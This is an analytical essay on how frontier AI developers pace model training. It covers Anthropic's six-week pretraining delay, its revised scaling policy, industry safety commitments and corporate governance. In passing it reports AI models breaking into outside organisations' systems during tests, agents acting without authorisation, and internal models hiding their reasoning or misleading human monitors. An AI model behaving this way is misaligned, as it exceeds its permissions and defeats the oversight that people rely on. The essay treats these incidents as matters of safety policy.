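Amodei wrote in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text and other data, from November to January. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. WPXI reports that he was prepared to extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January.

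Anthropic had already dealt with several incidents during the year, and they probably influenced its view of how much security a stronger model would need. But nothing forced it to stop on a particular day, as the September incident forced OpenAI to do.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because Amodei says in a footnote, reported by the Russian magazine Profile, that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but not most, of the lost time. If it recovered a third, the net delay would be four weeks.

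METR's review of Anthropic estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range that Tech Trenches gives as 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have at the old pace, so Anthropic gives up more by waiting. But the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, so even with the delay Anthropic would advance much further than it did the year before.

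Amodei believes that a leading company can do more than a follower to move its rivals towards safer practices. On that view, if Anthropic lost its lead, it would also lose some influence over safety, which a purely commercial firm would not count as a loss. He admits, though, that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The company gave up other things at the same time. Profile reports that it had moved dozens of specialists to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though that number means little unless we know how serious the problems were. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse. Unlike the training delay, that hold can reduce sales immediately.

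Anthropic's last measure concerns recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental 14-day waiting period after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work.

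Anthropic probably gives up little under this restriction, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the additional help the new one would have given them. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, the restriction would apply on 56 days. Amodei presents it as a first step and wants the law to require a much longer period.

### One delay, two explanations

Anthropic had told investors about the training delay on 26 October, a month before the essay. The disclosure appeared in its public share prospectus under risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong for shareholders.

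NDTV reports that the prospectus put the delay at more than a month, which is consistent with at least six weeks. NDTV's headline is misleading, though, because Anthropic postponed the start of a training run rather than halting one.

The two accounts differ more on the reasons for the delay. According to NDTV, Anthropic told investors it wanted stronger protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. Amodei's essay cites both security and alignment. Better security protects the public, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might wait for it too. A delay for alignment is a clearer case of accepting the alignment tax. Neither account shows how much of the six weeks each purpose required.

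In the prospectus, Anthropic also treats waiting mainly as a threat to the business, warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic made a similar point in an earlier draft. It wrote that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. Wang and Soni note that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

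CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites another passage, in which the company acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A delay is meant to reduce that danger. The company was therefore warning investors both that waiting could hurt the business and that not waiting could leave models unsafe.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety and will not pace the frontier on its own. The six-week delay is a partial exception, since Anthropic adopted it without asking rivals to match it. But it is a small one, and Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable".

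The documents differ partly because a prospectus has to warn shareholders about anything that could reduce profits, while the essay was meant to persuade lawmakers. Money was not the immediate constraint in either case. Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. It could easily afford to wait six weeks, but it risked its position against rivals.

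### Were the delays real?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its alignment and security are good enough. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that such a delay might not change the company's plans, because it might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training.

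The prospectus is the strongest evidence that Anthropic did change its schedule, because a false statement in it could expose the company to legal action. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that something moved. Other commenters on the same post argue that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be sacrificing trust for a very small gain. These are good reasons, but they don't answer Archimedes's objection, because a company could truthfully report a changed date even if the change cost it almost nothing.

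METR is a possible witness because it had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company disclosed the delay to investors during that time. But WPXI and Tech Trenches report only its findings about the speed of progress, and Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. This is a fair objection to any suggestion that Anthropic had stopped competing, but much weaker evidence that the training delay was fake. Models released in November had already been through pretraining, so postponing the next run could not have kept them off the market. If the delay hurts the company, it will do so when the next generation arrives late,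 and by then its effect will be hard to separate from that of ordinary technical problems.

Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic's 2026 warnings about AI tended to come close to a product launch or a step towards the share sale, although the blog concedes it cannot prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic released so many models and raised so much money that year that almost any date would have been close to one or the other.

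The 14-day rule is easier to criticise. Anthropic decides what counts as capability research, which the rule forbids, and what counts as safety research, which it allows. The same experiment can serve both, such as one that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge such cases, but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of what the new model did. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

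OpenAI's pauses are also hard to verify. According to The Straits Times, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These notices let outsiders confirm that some incidents took place, but not which training runs stopped or for how long.

A company could remove much of the doubt without publishing its plans. Before deciding to wait, it could give an embedded evaluator the run's intended start date and the conditions for going ahead. The evaluator could then check the company's computing cluster records and report whether the run was ready and whether the company met its own conditions. Estimating what the company gave up would still involve judgement, because nobody can observe the model it would have built in those weeks.

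### Other developers

Google continued to release models while Anthropic waited. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google may still have held something back, because neither company's releases show whether it postponed training.

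In September, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the company's postponement of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He used the delay to suggest that the industry did not need to slow down together, since a company could wait when it had reason to.

Silence from xAI or Chinese developers would be weak evidence about whether they had delayed a model. A company has no duty to announce a delay and may not want rivals to find out. OpenAI complained in its November essay that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards.

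## Do customers, staff and investors reward a developer for waiting?

A developer that waits gives something up, but it may also attract recruits, customers and investors who prefer a careful company. Two chief executives argue that this reward is large. Anthropic's Amodei thinks the reward can move the whole industry towards safer practices, but he wants laws as well. Meta's Zuckerberg thinks it makes an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary.

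### The race to the top

Amodei calls his version the "Race to the Top". It works in four steps:

1. A company adopts a responsible practice and makes it public.
2. Some job candidates choose the company because of that practice.
3. They tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei says he asks such recruits to do this.
4. Those companies take up the practice so as not to lose more recruits.

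According to Amodei, rivals almost always become more interested in a practice once a few job candidates have mentioned it, and customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He gives no figures. Embedded evaluators are a plausible example, because Anthropic promised in September to admit them and within days OpenAI agreed to do the same. But EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that the summer's hacking incidents may have forced both companies to act.

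When rivals copy a practice, it also costs the company that started it less, because that company no longer loses business to them. In the invented example at the beginning, a much smaller reward would then make waiting worthwhile.

The race to the top among developers should spread easy practices, such as publishing a risk report, more readily than long delays. A rival will copy a delay only if the recruits and reputation it would lose by carrying on outweigh what it would gain in the market.

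Recruits may also exaggerate how much they care about a developer's safety practices, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so some may praise a safety practice to seem like a good fit. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that had adopted the practice could drop it after discovering its mistake.

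### Does a company have to lead to set an example?

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example. Its rivals may copy its safety practices, but they also build faster to keep up. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" between the influence a lead gives Anthropic and the speed it adds to the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company not in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that a company in second place could set an example without pushing the frontier forward.

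Whether Anthropic needs to lead therefore depends on how much influence it would lose by falling to a close second, which nobody has measured. A company far behind would probably struggle to attract the best researchers, so its example would count for little. But Amodei's footnote makes it hard for Anthropic to justify refusing a few weeks' delay by saying it must stay first. Gan's model also gives Mowshowitz some support, because rivals in the model slow down a little when one developer does.

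### What can buyers see?

In a post on X on 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have a strong reason to align AI agents because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes his prediction that any developer that neglects alignment "will fall behind". He also mentioned legal liability and offered Meta's own delay as evidence. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security.

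His argument is strongest when a failure hurts the buyer and the buyer can see it. Muse can book flights, answer email and cancel subscriptions, and a customer who gets the wrong ticket will notice. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, in *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026), describes a second agent, Sentinel, that watches Muse and can ask for a person's approval when Muse may be about to exceed its authority. Meta would have reason to build Sentinel even if it cared only about sales.

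Other failures put less pressure on the seller:

| Failure | Who suffers | What the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| An agent books the wrong flight | The buyer | The mistake, usually soon |
| A model gives a false but convincing explanation | The buyer | Perhaps nothing |
| A model breaks into a company's systems during a test | That company | Nothing, unless the news comes out |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | The model did what the criminal asked |

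Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 were break-ins at outside organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Customers could not have reacted at the time. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed its May break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

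A developer can lose sales once such news is out. A business that reads about the attack on Hugging Face may hesitate to give that developer's agents access to its own systems. But this pressure depends on disclosure, and a developer that expects to lose customers has a reason not to disclose.

In the hospital case, the market can even discourage safety. A safeguard that blocks the attack makes the product less useful to the criminal and may annoy honest security researchers whose requests look similar. Neither group will pay extra to protect the hospital.

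Meta's history is another reason to doubt that commercial incentives are enough to prevent harm. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". It also reports that in August Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states, which alleged that it had designed its social media to be addictive for young users and misled consumers about the risks. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but if they are true, the need to keep customers did not prevent the harm, and Meta agreed to pay only after legal action.

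### Do customers buy from careful developers?

The success of Meta's Muse app shows that a delay need not ruin a product. Jawa Pos reports that within weeks of its release on 8 September, Muse was the most popular free app in both Apple's and Google's stores. But nobody can tell whether the safety work attracted any users, because Meta did not release an earlier, less safe version for comparison. The app reached the top even though, according to KTVU, Meta's Muse AI had broken into another company during a test about a month before the release.

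Anthropic's sales are equally hard to interpret. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public for part of that time, so a developer can hold back a model and still grow very fast. But those customers may have bought from Anthropic because its models were good at their work, not because it waited.

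There is some sign that customers respond to risks to themselves. Mowshowitz earlier cited their concerns about data retention as one reason Anthropic's third-quarter growth was slow by its standards. That fits Zuckerberg's argument, but it doesn't show that customers will pay to protect anyone else. A better test would offer businesses models of equal ability and price but different safety records, and see which they chose.

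### Do staff push their employers to wait?

Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, so they probably have more influence over a developer than a single customer does. Many of them want the industry to be able to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

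The signatories want the option of slowing down, but they do not ask their employers to stop training or to delay any particular model. They include senior company leaders such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Zuckerberg later rejected industry-wide coordination.

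The statement is evidence against relying on the race to the top alone. It says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. If recruits and staff rewarded caution enough to outweigh that pressure, there would be less need to ask a government for help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

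Resigning can be a much larger sacrifice than signing a statement that one's own managers support. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence. People recruited with a promise of caution may be the first to object when their company hurries. But someone who resigns leaves the decisions to those who stay, and may have no slower frontier developer to join.

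Concerns about unreleased models became public in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that management would put profits before safety. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a split between worried workers and managers who wanted to keep their companies' competitive position.

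The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's staff alone, so the article doesn't show how common these views are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company promised to stop training. Anthropic announced its six-week delay six days later, but the article cannot have caused the delay, because the company had already told investors about it in October.

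### Anthropic's share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay in his essay. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de, says the stock market rewarded the announcement. The shares had closed at $91.88 the previous Friday. They were up 7.8% at $99.07 during the morning in New York, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie steigt* (2026), and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

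The rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. MSCI, whose stock indexes many investment funds copy, added Anthropic at the close of trading that same day, so those funds needed to buy the shares regardless of the delay. According to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), the price had already gained about 11% on Friday, before the essay appeared.

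Index buying may not explain the whole rise either. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined another major index. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations and reports of a coming announcement about encryption.

Journalists and financial sites disagreed on whether the delay helped. MarketBeat classed the delay as neutral news in one automated summary that day and as negative in another. The Chinese financial site 中财网 said in *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) that the safety proposals and the encryption work had eased some investors' concerns.

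Investors could also read about the delay in the prospectus before the shares began trading, so the offer price should already have reflected part of its cost. Even a large cost would have been hard to detect on a day when the price rose by 16%. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the rise, and six weeks of its entire sales, at the third-quarter rate of about $1.3 billion a week, would be $7.8 billion, or roughly 0.6% of that value.

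The same caution applies when the share price falls. The shares first fell below their offer price of $83 on 24 November, when Axios published the employees' concerns. But Zoller (2026), in *NASDAQ-Titel Anthropic-Aktie und S&P 500*, reports a broad sell-off of technology shares that day, so the concerns may not have caused the fall.

The share sale is somewhat better evidence. The prospectus warned investors about delays, and they still paid more than the expected $70 to $78 a share. UA.News reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record. A short delay therefore did not stop Anthropic from raising money, though investors may have bought the shares despite the delay.

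### Who would profit from a slower industry?

Some critics suspect that leading developers want to slow down because it would benefit their businesses. An EconoTimes article first published in The Conversation argues that a joint slowdown would let them earn back what they have spent on existing models. It could also help them avoid stricter laws and give them an excuse if progress stalled. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up.

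The financial part of this argument is plausible. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cutting costs by about 4% would have removed the loss, although many infrastructure costs are fixed. But the argument applies to a slowdown that everyone joins. A company that waits alone saves some money on training but loses customers to its rivals. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier is also evidence against the suggestion that progress is stalling.

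David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. UA.News contrasts this with economist Alex Tabarrok's observation that the debate over AI rules is taking place in public, before voters who are wary of the industry. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, a rule that suits Anthropic could reduce the danger from AI. Lawmakers would need to check whether smaller firms could afford to comply.

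Chip makers have the opposite interest, because they sell more when developers race to build larger models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said a company should pause if its product is unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Investors in AI companies may share some of this interest. Zoller cites the market analyst Fiona Cincotta, who warned that slower data centre construction could reduce Anthropic's future revenue and valuation.

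A slowdown might not reduce demand for chips by much. At the same event as Huang, Amodei said that companies were using perhaps only 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. Developers could still need more chips to serve those customers. Nvidia would therefore lose more from a limit on total computing power than from a rule that delayed training but let developers use the chips for existing models.

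## Do companies keep safety promises when a rival moves ahead?

Recruits, customers and investors can reward a developer's caution only if they can see it and expect it to last. A developer can help by publishing a policy that says when it will hold back a model. That promise is easy to keep while the danger is distant, but harder when a model needs safeguards that aren't ready and a rival is about to release its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI prepared for this by rewriting their promises so that they no longer have to keep part of them if a rival is less careful.

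### How a safety policy is meant to work

A typical policy works in four steps:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which a model may proceed only with stated safeguards.
2. It tests new models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has reached it, the company puts the safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops training or releasing the model until they are.

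Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The policy led Anthropic to add protections but did not stop any release. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model's weights. It added them because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders.

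The company had also revised the policy after falling short of it. In 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since hurried tests can miss dangers, but the company itself decided whether it had kept its promise and what the next version of the policy would require.

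### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge to pause with narrower promises.

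Under the old policy, reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own aims and explain how it had dealt with them. Reaching it would not have forced a pause by itself, although the timing looks suspicious.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models:

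| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
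| A rival is close behind or ahead, and its safeguards are weak | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's list omits the situation in the last row, where competitive pressure not to wait is strongest. Even in the first row, the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not define "significant", and Amodei says that leads among American developers are short.

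The promises also apply only at a high level of ability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double speed would multiply them by 9 × 9, or 81.

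METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed seems close to that threshold, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's test covers AI capabilities overall. Anthropic also compares the new rate with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, which may not be the previous year's rate. Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

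None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 concerns cyberattacks, so none required Anthropic to hold back Mythos, but it did so anyway. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The 2026 delays show that a company can wait without having promised to, though outsiders had less reason to expect the delays without a promise.

### Was the change justified?

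Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused alone. If the others carried on without strong protections, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

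Critics answered that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on what its rivals did, it could have said so from the start. They had read the earlier policy as unconditional, so they saw the change as very large.

In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic therefore oversimplified in 2026 when it described the old policy as not taking rivals into account. But the footnote was an exception to a general duty to stop. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has that duty only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are safe. Anyone who wants Anthropic to wait must now show that one of those conditions holds, whereas Anthropic previously had to show that a rival's conduct justified an exception.

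Anthropic's argument holds only if its absence would barely slow its rivals and its presence makes them safer. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when one developer stops, which counts against the first claim. But the model treats all developers as equally dangerous, so it may overstate the benefit of the most careful one stopping. Anthropic estimates neither effect. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge because it expected pressure from careless rivals to force it to choose.

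There is a case for dropping a safety promise early, because a company that expects to break it under pressure misleads people by keeping it on paper. Under the new policy, governments at least have warning that they can't rely on Anthropic to stop alone.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

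OpenAI's version keeps more of the original promise than Anthropic's does. Its requirements apply until it announces an exception, and even then its safeguards must be more protective than the rival's. But if the rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with safeguards that are only slightly better.

The condition about overall risk might not prevent this either. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards, and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Each might honestly conclude that its contribution is too small to matter, but together they have added about five points.

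The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. In November, it published safeguards for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training environments without internet access and a mechanism that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures make it easier to stop a misbehaving model, but they don't show whether OpenAI would hold back a finished model while a rival released one.

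Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also said that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. It said this in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which presented the safeguards as recommendations for the industry. The company revised the framework that September.

### Why a conditional promise may never take effect

A single company can reasonably promise, "We will stop if the others do." The company avoids giving up a lead for nothing, and its rivals learn that they can slow down without being overtaken. The company could lose much more by promising to stop unconditionally, and rivals may not believe that promise anyway.

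But if every company makes this conditional promise and nobody stops first, they can all continue without breaking it. They could also all stop and still keep it, much as Fudenberg and Koh's two firms may either race or pace when the danger is moderate. The promise gives the companies no date or signal for switching from continuing to stopping.

Anthropic's conditions are harder to meet because they require evidence about every relevant rival. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals and, for each one, an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that the rival is safe. If the chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of getting that evidence for all four (0.8 to the power of 4). One secretive or careless developer is enough to cancel the promise to match the others. Developers also have reasons to keep their safeguards and progress private, so even a careful rival may not provide the evidence.

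Amodei made a different kind of promise in his November essay. He believes that developers can build AI safely, but wrote that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe rather than on what rivals do. They would have to conclude that their own company could not build AI safely, at a time when stopping would cost it the most.

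### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made joint promises in front of governments. This could solve part of the problem, because each company can see that its rivals have promised the same thing.

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments on AI (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments did not include withholding a model that did badly in the tests.

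In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The wording allows no exceptions, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has kept the risk below them.

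The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has no such clause. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main provisions. Companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. They promise to make sure any problems are fixed, but not to keep a model off the market until then.

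| Promise | On withholding a model | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nothing | No common inspector | No set penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Stop if the company cannot keep risk below its own threshold | The company, which must explain what part outsiders play | No set penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No set penalty |

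The Accord has the most detailed checks and the weakest duty to wait. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a test method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules for auditors, but the problem is real. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors may win more work.

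Several large technology companies have not signed the Accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

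In December, the signatories agreed on deadlines for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company was to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. These promises are easier to verify than a general promise to be careful, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline.

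### How well have companies complied?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had joined the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little above 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

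These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, so actual security may have been better than the 17% score suggests. The study also cannot show whether companies will wait under pressure, because the 2023 commitments did not include a promise to wait.

The Seoul commitments allow a slightly closer test. Twenty companies eventually signed them, and in 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies. There is no comparable evidence on the harder part of the promise, which is to stop work if a model passes an intolerable threshold, because no signatory has publicly declared that it stopped for that reason.

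One dispute shows how minor the consequences of breaking a safety promise may be. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by not publishing enough safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The company faced an open letter and some bad publicity, and it kept selling the model.

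### Who inside a company can decide to wait?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public-benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This helps directors defend an expensive delay, but it does not oblige them to order one. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a member of the public who fears an early release cannot. The legal form probably matters less than who has the power to decide, because the boards of ordinary companies are also allowed to delay a product for the company's long-term good.

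At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve it. This requirement limits the use of the excuse a company in a race is most likely to make, but only if management admits to relying on it.

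In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But under version 3.0, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

OpenAI has a more direct way to stop a release. In October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so the committee was less independent than the structure suggests. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so other investors can neither remove him for delaying a model nor force him to delay one.

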